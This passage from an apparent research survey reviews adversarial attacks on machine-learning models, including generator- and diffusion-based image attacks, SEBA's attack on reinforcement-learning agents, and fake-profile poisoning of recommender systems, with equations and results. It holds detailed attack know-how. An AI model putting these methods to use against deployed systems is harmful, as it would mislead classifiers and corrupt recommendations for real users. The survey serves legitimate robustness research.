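Matyasko and Chau measured robustness as the size of the smallest change found that fooled the network, divided by the size of the image, so higher values are better. The table gives averages over ten runs under Carlini and Wagner's attack, along with the error rate on unaltered images.

| Defence | Fully connected, error (%) | Fully connected, robustness | LeNet-5, error (%) | LeNet-5, robustness |
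|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 0.124 | 0.64 | 0.148 |
| Adversarial training | 0.90 | 0.210 | 0.55 | 0.191 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.84 | 0.215 | 0.60 | 0.195 |
| Margin maximisation | 0.84 | 0.230 | 0.54 | 0.225 |
| Adversary critic | 1.18 | 0.272 | 0.93 | 0.278 |

Virtual adversarial training keeps predictions stable under small changes to the input without using labels, and margin maximisation pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. The changes needed to fool the network trained with the critic were 30% to 46% larger than those needed after ordinary adversarial training. Training with the critic also led to a higher error rate on unaltered images than the other defences did. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the error rate was also higher than with no defence.

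The adversarial training in this comparison used FGSM, which is weaker than PGD. Matyasko and Chau also cut Carlini and Wagner's search from 10,000 iterations to 1,000. A longer search could find smaller successful changes, so these values are upper estimates of how much change the networks can withstand. The results show an advantage over the defences tested, but not how the method compares with adversarial training that uses PGD.

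#### Are the attacks still adversarial examples?

Matyasko and Chau then checked whether attacks on their classifier changed what the images showed. They ran their own attack on the 10,000 MNIST test images and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label the results, one worker per image. The table gives the percentage of images labelled as the attack's target class and the percentage labelled as the original class.

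| Defence | Fully connected, aimed-at class | Fully connected, original class | LeNet-5, aimed-at class | LeNet-5, original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 98.74 | 2.54 | 96.53 |
| Adversarial training | 19.02 | 77.21 | 19.1 | 75.94 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 35.08 | 59.68 | 26.8 | 67.73 |
| Margin maximisation | 60.47 | 34.52 | 81.77 | 13.15 |
| Adversary critic | 87.99 | 9.86 | 92.29 | 6.51 |

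People thought nearly every altered digit still looked like the original on the undefended networks. On the networks trained with the critic, about nine in ten looked to them like the class the classifier had assigned, so most of those attacks did not cause a mistake, and counting them as successes would greatly overstate the networks' weakness.

The critic does not explain all of the agreement between people and the classifier. Margin maximisation uses no critic, yet people agreed with the classifier on 82% of the altered digits for LeNet-5. Fooling a robust network requires larger changes, which are more likely to alter what a digit looks like. Compared with margin maximisation, training with the critic raised agreement by about 11 percentage points on LeNet-5 and 28 on the fully connected network. The test used the same attack as the training, and a different attack might find changes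 that fool the network without changing the digit.

### Which systems have three learners

The attackers in Rob-GAN and AI-GAN take an active part in training, but they do not learn. The table lists the networks that do.

| System | Learners | Fixed players | Does the model under attack learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Player GAN | Generator, discriminator, classifier | None | Yes |
| Rob-GAN | Generator, classifying discriminator | PGD attacker | Yes, as part of the discriminator |
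| AI-GAN, white-box | Generator, classifying discriminator | PGD attacker, target model | No |
| AI-GAN, black-box | Generator, classifying discriminator, surrogate | PGD attacker, target model | No |
| Adversary critic | Classifier, critic | Attack algorithm | Yes |

The Three-Player GAN and the black-box form of AI-GAN therefore have three learners. AI-GAN's third learner is a surrogate that copies the frozen target, as in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation. Only the Three-Player GAN trains three separate networks that include the model under attack, though Vandenhende and colleagues froze the classifier for part of their toy experiment.

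## Systems that replace the similarity discriminator with a fixed rule

A similarity discriminator changes throughout training, and so does the standard of realism that the generator has to meet. Some attack systems use a fixed standard instead. Adversarial Example Games and M3D cap the change to each pixel, AT-GAN compares the generator's output with that of a frozen copy of the generator, and several recent attacks rely on a pretrained image model. Dropping the discriminator also leaves room to train other models, and Adversarial Example Games and M3D train classifiers against the generator.

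### Adversarial Example Games

In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who cannot query the target model. They call this the NoBox (non-interactive black box) setting. The attacker knows only a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ that includes the target, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and has a dataset similar to the target's training data. The attacker can also train a representative classifier $f_c$ from the same class.

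The generator $g$ receives an image $x$, its true label $y$ and random noise $z$, and outputs an altered image. It plays against the representative classifier:

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}_\epsilon} \; \min_{f_c \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_c(g(x, y, z)), y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, and $\mathcal{G}_\epsilon$ contains only generators whose outputs always stay within $\epsilon$ of the original image. This limit is the game's only measure of realism. In the experiments, the generator's last layer enforces it by scaling every change to fit an $L_\infty$ cap.

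In Adversarial Example Games, the generator and the representative classifier are trained with opposing objectives, because the classifier learns to give altered images their true labels. The target model is not part of the game and supplies no feedback. The surrogate in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation, by contrast, learns to copy the target's outputs, including its mistakes.

The classifier could learn to classify altered images well by getting worse at unaltered ones. Attacks against such a classifier would have little use, because real targets classify unaltered images well. Bose and colleagues therefore add a term, with weight $\lambda$, for the classifier's loss on unaltered images. They found that the most effective attacks needed this term.

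#### The minimax theorem

The main theoretical result is about which player has to commit first. In the objective above, the generator commits to its attacks and the classifier then responds. If the classifier committed first, the generator could tailor its attacks to a known opponent, which would normally be an advantage. Writing $\varphi$ for the expected loss, Bose and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the order makes no difference:

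$$\min_{f} \, \max_{g} \; \varphi(f, g) \; = \; \max_{g} \, \min_{f} \; \varphi(f, g)$$

Here $f$ can be any classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, and $g$ any generator that respects the cap. When the order makes no difference, the game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve its objective by changing only its own parameters. If the loss at equilibrium is $v$ and $\lambda$ is zero, every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ has an average loss of at least $v$ on the generator's attacks. In the worst case, an attacker who has never seen the target does as well as one with full access to the most robust classifier in $\mathcal{F}$.

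The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The loss is convex.
- The distance between images is convex.
- The generator can be any measurable function that respects the cap.
- The class $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, so averaging the outputs of two of its classifiers gives another classifier in the class.

Bose and colleagues' proof replaces each generator with the distribution of altered images it produces. The expected loss is linear in this distribution, and the permitted distributions form a compact convex set, so a standard minimax theorem applies.

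Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not meet the last two assumptions. Averaging the outputs of two ResNet-18s, for example, does not generally give a function that a single ResNet-18 can compute. Bose and colleagues argue that networks can still approximate the equilibrium, but they leave open whether gradient training would reach it.

Even where the theorem holds, the guarantee may be weak, because $v$ is low if the class contains a very robust classifier. Adding models to the class can lower $v$ but never raise it, so an attacker who knows less about the target gets a weaker guarantee.

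In one simple case, Bose and colleagues derive the best attack exactly. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and all classifiers are linear. If $w^*$ contains the weights of the classifier that does best under attack and none of them is zero, the optimal generator outputs

$$g^*(x, y) = x - y \, \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w^*)$$

This is the FGSM step against that classifier. It moves every item in a class by the same amount towards the other class. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the best attack on more flexible classifiers instead pushed the corners of the crescents closer together.

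#### Transfer results

Bose and colleagues capped changes at 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. They first attacked models whose architecture they knew but whose training images they did not have. On MNIST, their attack succeeded 89.5% of the time, the same as the best competing method, an input-diversity attack that randomly transforms the image at each step of its search. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0%.

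Next they trained the generator with one architecture and attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that had other architectures. The table gives the classifiers' error rate in per cent, averaged over the four architectures not used to train the generator.

| Architecture used for the attack | Adversarial Example Games | Input-diversity attack | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9 | 81.1 | 66.9 |
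| DenseNet-121 | 91.4 | 65.9 | 59.5 |
| VGG-16 | 91.2 | 62.1 | 49.3 |

The classifiers also misclassified 7% to 13% of unaltered images, so the attacks did not cause all of these errors. Part of the lead may come from weak baselines. Bose and colleagues took each competing method's settings from its original paper, and one of those methods produced error rates of only 13% to 24%. Still, the trained generator's results hardly depended on which architecture the attacker had, while the input-diversity attack worked well only when the attacker had ResNet-18.

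Adversarial training with PGD greatly reduced the attack's effect. The attack raised the error rate from 12.9% to 21.6% on a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, and from 0.8% to 5.9% on an MNIST network. AdvGAN's entry in the MNIST challenge had done slightly better against the same kind of training, but entrants could develop their attacks on a robust network of their own, whereas Bose and colleagues used source models that were not robust.

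### M3D: two surrogates that learn to disagree

*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) trains one generator against two surrogate models. Both surrogates, which the paper calls discriminators, are ordinary image classifiers, and neither measures realism. The system, M3D, is for targeted attacks, which aim to make the hidden target model output a particular wrong label $t$.

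#### Why disagreement should help

Let $h_b$ be the hidden target, $h_s$ a surrogate and $f_t$ a function that always answers $t$. If $\mathcal{E}(a, b)$ is the average difference between the predictions of $a$ and $b$ on the altered images, Zhao and colleagues show that, with high probability,

$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, f_t) \leq \mathcal{E}(h_s, f_t) + \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \mathcal{E}(h, h') + \Omega$$

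The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains all classifiers that do well on the task, and $\Omega$ is a minor term that comes from estimating the averages on a finite sample. An attack that fools the surrogate also fools the target if the two models agree on the altered images. The attacker cannot measure that agreement, so the bound uses the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$.

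M3D reduces both terms, whereas most transfer attacks reduce only the first. The two surrogates' outputs have to differ as much as possible so that the generator trains against something close to the worst case. Suppose the attacker wants the target to label photographs of dogs as owls, and both surrogates already label an altered photograph of a dog "owl". In their next update, the surrogates learn to label that photograph differently from each other while still classifying unaltered photographs correctly. One of them may now label it "dog", and the generator has to change it further until both label it "owl" again. After many rounds, the attack should depend on features that many different classifiers use.

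#### The training schedule

Let $\mathcal{L}_a$ be the surrogates' loss on the altered images measured against the label $t$, $\mathcal{L}_d$ the $L_1$ distance between their two outputs on those images, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ their ordinary classification loss on unaltered images. Both surrogates start as pretrained classifiers with the same architecture. Each batch of training images goes through three steps:

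1. The generator alters the images, and a clipping operation keeps every pixel within 16 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. With both surrogates fixed, the generator takes one step to reduce $\mathcal{L}_a + \mathcal{L}_d$.
3. With the generator fixed, both surrogates take one step to reduce $\mathcal{L}_c - \mathcal{L}_d$.

M3D trains a generator and two surrogate models, with no similarity discriminator. The surrogates make the generator's task harder only by giving different predictions from each other. They are not trained to copy the target model or to label altered images correctly.

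The bound does not guarantee that the trained generator will succeed. It uses the largest disagreement among all good classifiers, but training finds only a disagreement between two networks of the same design, which may be smaller.

#### Targeted black-box results

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which hidden ImageNet classifiers gave the label the attacker wanted. TTP was the strongest earlier generator-based attack, and Zhao and colleagues took its figures from the original TTP paper.

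| Surrogates | Hidden target | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 45.87 | 81.91 |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 27.18 | 68.41 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 58.90 | 92.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 57.11 | 90.06 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 78.15 | 92.41 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 80.56 | 93.85 |

An ablation shows that the disagreement term accounts for most of the gain. With one frozen ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attacks on ResNet-152 succeeded 78.36% of the time. Using two trainable surrogates without the disagreement term raised this only to 79.51%, and adding the term raised it to 93.85%. On a network trained on stylised images, the three rates were 24.18%, 31.48% and 65.36%. The ablation separates the effect of training an extra player from the effect of its feedback, which GraphAttacker's tests could not do.

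Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. The attack's success rates were 7.8% and 0.9% on two networks trained against small $L_\infty$ changes. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the size limit to 32, the rates rose to 65.2% and 22.8%.

In a test on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, the attack succeeded 23% to 61% of the time across five target classes, compared with 0% to 26% for TTP. The test was fairly lenient, since any of the ten labels the service returned could count, and "dog" counted as a match for "bulldog".

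In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues scaled up the generator's changes and showed classifiers only those changes, without the photographs. With ResNet-50s as surrogates, a DenseNet-121 labelled 53.7% of these patterns as the target class. The generator had evidently learned to draw faint features of that class over the original image. A cap on the change to each pixel allows such a pattern as readily as random noise of the same size.

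### AT-GAN: a frozen copy as the reference

Wang, He and Hopcroft (2019), in *AT-GAN*, use a discriminator at first and then discard it. In the first stage, they train a GAN whose generator turns random noise $z$ and a label $y$ into an image of class $y$. In the second stage, they freeze this generator as $G_{\text{orig}}$ and train a copy, $G_{\text{attack}}$, to minimise

$$\alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \beta \, \lVert G_{\text{orig}}(z, y) + P - G_{\text{attack}}(z, y) \rVert_2$$

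The first term is low when the target model gives the attacker's chosen wrong label. The second is low when the two generators produce nearly the same image from the same noise and label, with a little random noise $P$ added to smooth the result. AT-GAN builds images from scratch, so there is no original photograph to compare them with, and the frozen copy supplies the reference image.

The target model is frozen as well. Only $G_{\text{attack}}$ learns in the second stage, which is therefore ordinary minimisation and not a game.

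AT-GAN's attack images must differ from real ones in ways that affect a classifier. They fooled one 98.7% of the time, although it was 99% accurate on real digits and would be equally accurate on other digits from the same distribution. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' argument that the attack images follow almost the same distribution as real data because they stay close to the output of a generator that has learned that distribution.

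On four MNIST models adversarially trained with an iterative attack, AT-GAN had a reported success rate of 90.0% to 99.7%, compared with 5.9% to 81.1% for PGD. But PGD had to keep every pixel change within 0.3, while AT-GAN had a distance penalty but no cap. Wang and colleagues also assume that each image still shows class $y$. In the adversary critic study described earlier, people often agreed with a robust network's answer on an altered digit. Without a similar human check, it is unclear how many of AT-GAN's successes are real mistakes by the target.

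AT-GAN's transfer results were mixed. Its images made against one MNIST model fooled another undefended model 65.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for PGD. On three adversarially trained versions of the second model, AT-GAN's success rates were 17.2% to 27.9%, compared with 4.1% to 6.5% for PGD.

#### Identifying people from skeleton data

*Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2026) applies AT-GAN to a security task, attacking a network that identifies people by how they walk. The paper appeared online in 2026 but comes from a 2023 conference. The network's data come from laser-scanner videos of nine people, reduced to the positions of 13 joints in three-frame sequences.

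AT-GAN's attack generator was trained against a frozen target model, which was then retrained on the generated sequences as a defense. The target model therefore learns only after the generator has finished training, so the generator never has to adapt to the improved version.

The study covers two networks, one trained only on real data and the other on an equal mix of real sequences and ordinary GAN output. The table shows how much, in percentage points, retraining lowered the success rate of five attacks that the networks had not trained on.

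| Attack | Network trained on real data | Network trained on mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| PGD | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Random noise | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Momentum FGSM | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 13.5 | 11.0 |

Some of the first network's improvement probably did not come from greater robustness. The attack success rate includes every misclassified attack sample, even those the network would have misclassified anyway. Retraining raised that network's accuracy on real test data from 66.5% to 71.5%, which would by itself lower the success rate. The second network's accuracy barely changed, from 72.2% to 72.7%, so its gains are better evidence that the adversarial sequences helped. Zalameda and colleagues left tests against GAN-based attacks for future work.

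The frozen copy kept the quality of the sequences fairly stable. On a scale from 1 to 9, the original generator's sequences scored 4.35 and the attack generator's scored 4.10, while real data scored 8.38. A frozen copy can only preserve the original generator's realism, and that generator scored about half as high as real data.

### Frozen diffusion models

More recent attacks use a diffusion model as their standard of realism. The model learns to estimate the noise added to real images, and it can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. An attacker can download a trained diffusion model and steer its output without changing its weights.

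Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, do this with a model from OpenAI. Suppose they want an image of a dog that a classifier will label as an owl. At each step, the diffusion model removes some noise in the direction of a dog, giving $\bar{x}$. The attack then adds a small push towards the wrong label $t$:

$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + \sigma^2 s \, \nabla_{\bar{x}} \log p_f(t \mid \bar{x})$$

Here $p_f(t \mid \bar{x})$ is the target's confidence in "owl", $\sigma$ is the noise level at that step and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. The next denoising step tends to remove any part of the push that looks like noise. The attacker can also supply a reference photograph, and the system blends its most important regions into the result. After the last step, the system uses the target's gradient to adjust the starting noise and repeats the process, for a total of three rounds.

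ScoreAdv does not train any networks. Like PGD, it searches separately for each image, and it needs up to 1,000 denoising steps per round. It avoids the instability of GAN training but is slower than a trained generator.

In tests on ImageNet, ScoreAdv attacks that used a ResNet-50's gradients fooled that network 97.6% of the time and nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. The corresponding rates were 94.4% and 23.8% for PGD, and 92.1% and 49.7% for AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack. ScoreAdv also had the best FID (a measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower is better), at 44.9 compared with 72.7 for PGD.

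Huang and Tang say that GAN-based attacks suffer from unstable training and poor image quality. Their main comparisons include gradient-based, colour-based and diffusion attacks but no trained GAN attack, so the results do not show how large their method's advantage over GAN-based attacks is. Freezing the realism model does not remove the conflict between realism and attack strength. When Huang and Tang increased $s$, the attack succeeded more often, but very high values made the images worse.

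Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same conflict in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They report that pursuing visual similarity and attack success together often leads to unstable optimisation and to "reward hacking", in which the attack becomes more successful by reducing visual quality. To separate the goals, they first fine-tune a small add-on to the diffusion model, using a fixed formula for visual similarity, and then strengthen the attack with feedback from a surrogate classifier.

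#### Do the images look real to people?

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three diffusion attacks and three colour-changing attacks. Its 346 participants each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". An attack passed only if there was statistical evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. This is a stricter test than AdvGAN's human study, which only found no evidence that people preferred the originals.

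None of the six attacks passed. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably required larger changes than an undefended network would. Fazlija and colleagues tested DiffAttack but not ScoreAdv. The two had similar FIDs in Huang and Tang's comparison, 48.6 for DiffAttack and 44.9 for ScoreAdv. A good automatic score is therefore weak evidence that people will accept the images as real.

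### Choosing between a fixed rule and a discriminator

A fixed rule, such as a pixel cap, stays the same throughout training, whereas a discriminator can become too strong or too weak relative to the generator. Anyone can also check whether an image satisfies the cap, which makes success rates easier to compare. Extra learned models can be very useful for transfer when they are trained to disagree about labels, as M3D's ablation shows.

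A pixel cap's main weakness is that it ignores structure. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change many pixel values by far more than 16, although the picture looks the same. A faint owl pattern laid over a photograph of a dog stays within the cap. A discriminator trained on many real photographs could in principle learn to accept the shifted photograph and reject the one with the owl pattern, and a diffusion model learns similar information during training.

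A learned discriminator is not always stricter than a fixed rule, though. Many of GraphAttacker's successful attacks failed a fixed limit on similarity even though its generator had trained against a discriminator. AdvGAN's ablation does not settle which is stricter, because it did not measure realism. A direct test would be to train the same generator against the same target twice, once with a discriminator and once with a fixed rule, and compare the images at equal success rates using ratings like those in *SCOOTER*.

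## SEBA and TrialAttack: when the damage shows only later

An attacker can tell immediately from a classifier's loss whether an altered image has fooled it, but other attacks do their damage later. A robot that misreads one camera frame may fall many steps later, and a fake account on a shopping site affects the recommendations only after the site retrains its model. To train a generator for such attacks, the attacker needs an estimate of the eventual damage.

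SEBA attacks reinforcement-learning agents that act on images, and it trains a critic to predict their future reward. TrialAttack generates fake users for recommender systems, and one of its modules estimates how much each fake user will influence the recommendations. Both also have a similarity discriminator.

### How SEBA attacks an agent

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents whose policy $\pi$ turns a camera frame into an action, such as the forces on a simulated robot's joints. The attacker has black-box access to the policy and also observes the reward after each action. In practice, the attacker needs a simulator in which to run the agent many times.

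The generator $G$ takes a frame $s$ and outputs a change to every pixel value, clipped to at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The agent then chooses its action from the altered frame $s'$. Altering the frame does not itself move the robot, so it does harm only if it leads the agent to a worse action.

The shadow critic $Q$ estimates the total reward that the agent will collect from now on if it sees $s'$, takes action $a$ and stays under attack. It trains on the loss

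$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s'_t, a_t) - y_t)^2\big], \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'_{t+1})}\big[Q(s'_{t+1}, a)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent has just received a reward of 1, and the critic's estimates are 60 for the current frame and 50 for the next. Then $y_t$ is 50.5, so the update lowers the current frame's estimate. When the robot falls, the low rewards first reduce the estimates for the frames just before the fall. Repeated updates then carry the reduction back to earlier frames, so the critic can eventually predict the fall well before it happens.

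The discriminator $D$ learns to tell clean frames from altered ones, and the generator trains on both networks' outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{k=1}^{B} \big[\log D(s_k) + \log(1 - D(s'_k))\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{k=1}^{B} \big(\log D(s'_k) - \lambda \, Q(s'_k, a_k)\big)$$

$B$ is the number of frames in a batch, and Huang and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1.

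The two minus signs in front of the critic's term cancel, so $\mathcal{L}_G$ contains $+\lambda Q$. Minimising it lowers the agent's estimated reward, which matches the paper's description. Elsewhere, however, Huang and colleagues give the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_G$ as $-\nabla Q$, leaving out the discriminator. Minimising the loss with that gradient would raise the agent's estimated reward. The minus sign there is probably a misprint, since the attack does reduce rewards.

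The critic's gradient also leaves out how changing the frame affects the agent's action. The attacker cannot calculate this effect because the policy is hidden, and the formula treats $a_k$ as fixed. The generator therefore learns how the critic's estimate varies with the frame for the same action. This can still work, because the agent chose its actions from the altered frames, so the critic can learn which patterns in a frame tend to precede low rewards. But the generator might also lower the estimate by making a standing robot look as though it had fallen, even if the agent then kept walking normally.

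### Training order and the world model

Huang and colleagues found that training the generator and the critic at the same time was often unstable, so they alternate:

1. They collect real experience and train a world model on it.
2. With the generator and discriminator fixed, they run the attack for 5,000 steps and update the critic.
3. With the critic fixed, they update the discriminator and generator for 5,000 steps.
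4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have completed 20 rounds.

The world model is a learned simulator. It compresses each frame into a short series of discrete codes, predicts the next codes and the reward from past frames and actions, and turns the predicted codes into a frame. It supplies four simulated steps for every real one, so the attacker needs 160,000 steps in the real environment instead of 800,000.

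The attack queries the agent 800,000 times with or without the world model, because the agent has to choose an action for imagined frames too. The world model therefore helps an attacker who can query the agent freely but needs to limit how much they run the environment, not one who has a limited number of agent queries.

The generator, discriminator and critic learn during the game, while the world model learns beforehand in the printed procedure. The agent under attack stays frozen. The critic's loss rewards only accurate predictions, so it does not train the critic to oppose the generator. The critic's role is similar to that of the surrogate in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation, except that the critic predicts the consequences of an attack instead of copying the target's outputs.

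### Effect on the agents' rewards

Huang and colleagues tested SEBA on five robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They compared it with eight other attacks under the same pixel cap, including these four:

- SimBA searches for a change to each frame by querying the agent.
- MAD uses white-box access to push the agent's action as far as possible from its original choice.
- PGD is the gradient search described earlier, applied to each frame.
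- OPTIMAL trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, with the agent's lost reward as its own reward.

The table shows the agent's average reward over ten runs. A lower reward means a stronger attack. The last row gives FID, which measures the distance between the set of clean frames and the set of altered frames.

| Task | No attack | SEBA | SimBA | MAD | PGD | OPTIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
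| Cheetah Run | 859.26 | 1.61 | 52.15 | 29.02 | 150.72 | 271.73 |
| Walker Walk | 944.28 | 35.74 | 68.77 | 149.58 | 342.78 | 631.30 |
| Walker Run | 718.15 | 17.09 | 32.87 | 38.63 | 118.35 | 325.86 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.90 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 26.19 | 232.30 | 592.64 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.60 | 1.25 | 4.86 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 331.91 |
| FID | – | 62.43 | 78.05 | 106.34 | 109.43 | 93.04 |

SEBA removed at least 96% of the reward on every task. In their text, Huang and colleagues compare it with PGD and OPTIMAL to show its lead, but SimBA and MAD came much closer to matching it. On Hopper Stand, nearly every attack reduced the reward to almost nothing, so the results on that task barely differ between attacks.

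PGD did worse even though it had the agent's gradients. The conjecture that PGD finds nearly the worst change within a cap concerned the loss on a single input, so this result does not contradict it. A change that has a large effect on one action may have little effect on the reward over a whole episode.

SEBA's other advantage is that the finished generator needs no queries. SimBA queries the agent 400 times per frame, so after 2,000 frames it has used as many queries as SEBA's entire training. OPTIMAL also needs no queries once trained, but its training took 4 million environment steps and 4 million queries. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search. A frame has $3 \times 84 \times 84 = 21{,}168$ values, and an attacker that learns by trial and error has to explore all of them, while SEBA's generator gets a gradient from the critic.

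On three Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, SEBA was weaker than PA-AD, an attack with white-box access. SEBA reduced the average score from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. PA-AD reduced the scores to 6, −21 and 443. A score of −21 in Pong means that the agent lost every point, whereas under SEBA's attack it still outscored its opponent on average. SEBA used 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 queries, while PA-AD used 2 million of each.

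Huang and colleagues also adapted SEBA to steer one component of the robot's action into a chosen interval a tenth as wide as its full range. SEBA succeeded 91.3% to 98.8% of the time across the five MuJoCo tasks, compared with 37.2% to 76.6% for PGD. They don't report how often the action fell in that interval when the frames were unaltered, so some of these successes may be actions the agent would have chosen anyway.

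### What each part of SEBA contributes

Huang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured both the reward and the image quality:

| Task | Full SEBA | No discriminator | Critic trained on clean frames | No world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 1.61 | 3.15 | 19.25 | 0.18 |
| Walker Walk | 35.74 | 22.64 | 118.11 | 36.01 |
| Walker Run | 17.09 | 22.44 | 60.27 | 28.04 |
| Reacher Hard | 0.30 | 0.33 | 12.98 | 0.00 |
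| Hopper Stand | 1.25 | 3.10 | 10.78 | 0.35 |
| FID | 62.43 | 97.18 | 60.72 | 63.98 |

Removing the discriminator had little effect on the rewards but increased the FID by more than half. Both versions had the same pixel cap, so the discriminator made the frames more similar to clean ones than the cap alone did. However, FID relies on a network trained on photographs, so it may not measure similarity between simulator frames well. The images were also not rated by people.

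Training the critic on clean frames weakened the attack on every task. Such a critic is not trained on the frames that the generator produces, so its estimates for them are less reliable. Even so, the attack it guided cut the reward on Walker Walk by 87%, more than MAD or PGD did.

Without the world model, the attack was slightly stronger on three tasks and slightly weaker on the two Walker tasks, so imagined experience did little harm, at least with rollouts of only four steps.

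### Poisoning a recommender system

A recommender system learns from many users' ratings or clicks which items each user is likely to want. In a poisoning attack, also called a shilling attack, the attacker adds fake user profiles to this training data, usually to promote a particular item. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, describe this as an optimisation problem with two levels. With $R$ for the real data and $F$ for the fake profiles, it is

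$$\max_F \; O(\theta^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{rec}}(\theta; R, F)$$

The inner level is the recommender's ordinary training, which produces the parameters $\theta^*$. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the fake profiles that make the trained model best serve the goal $O$. Limits on the number of fake users and on the number of items each can rate keep the attack affordable and hard to notice.

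Poisoning changes the target's parameters, whereas the attacks in earlier sections change only the input it classifies. Real users therefore receive different recommendations even though their own profiles are unaltered, so fake profiles are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far. Learning from fake profiles also has the opposite effect from adversarial training, because the recommender treats the fake ratings as real and becomes more useful to the attacker.

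### TrialAttack's influence module

Wu, Lian and colleagues introduced TrialAttack in *Triple Adversarial Learning for Influence based Poisoning Attack in Recommender Systems* (2021) to make fake profiles both harmful and hard to notice. Its generator turns random noise directly into fake users, a discriminator pushes them towards the behaviour of real users, and an influence module estimates how much each one would help the attack. The recommender itself is not one of these three players. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the influence module as an additional discriminator that assesses impact. All three modules train together, according to *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022), which used TrialAttack as a baseline.

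Measuring a fake user's influence exactly would mean training the recommender once with that user and once without. A generator needs such feedback for thousands of candidate profiles, which makes this impractical. The usual shortcut is an influence function, which estimates the result of retraining from the current model. If $\ell(z, \theta)$ is the training loss on a new profile $z$, adding that profile changes the parameters by roughly

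$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

and the attacker's objective by $\nabla_\theta O(\theta^*)^{\top} \Delta\theta$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, which describe how strongly the existing data hold each parameter in place. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) had already used an influence function to train LOKI, a reinforcement-learning attacker that practises on a simulated recommender. Wu and colleagues developed a new approximation for TrialAttack.

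They also prove that TrialAttack's fake users approximate the rating distribution of real users while still attacking efficiently. These two goals conflict less than they do for AdvGAN, because each fake profile can look plausible if real users with similar tastes exist, and the attack can work by adding an unusual number of such profiles. A discriminator that examines one profile at a time would not detect the excess, although one that examined the whole group might.

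On three real-world datasets, Wu and colleagues report that TrialAttack outperformed the best existing attacks and that its profiles were harder to detect.

### An independent test of TrialAttack

Li, Di and Chen, in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2022), included TrialAttack in a comparison with their own attack, DADA. They give its objective as

$$O = -\sum_{u} \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} \ln g(S_{ui} - S_{ut}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/b}}$$

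Here $S_{ui}$ is the recommender's score for user $u$ and item $i$, $t$ is the item the attacker wants to promote, $\Gamma_u$ is the user's current recommendation list, and $b$ is a constant. With $b = 1$, a listed item contributes 0.47 if the promoted item scores half a point below it, and 0.97 if the promoted item scores half a point above it. The sum keeps rising after the promoted item has entered a user's list, so some of the generator's training can be wasted on users the attack has already reached, whom DADA's objective ignores.

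Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the real users' behaviour but not the target's parameters, so the attacker trains against a surrogate recommender. This approach is still common. *IndirectAD* (2025), for example, trains its attack on a surrogate model before testing it on black-box recommenders.

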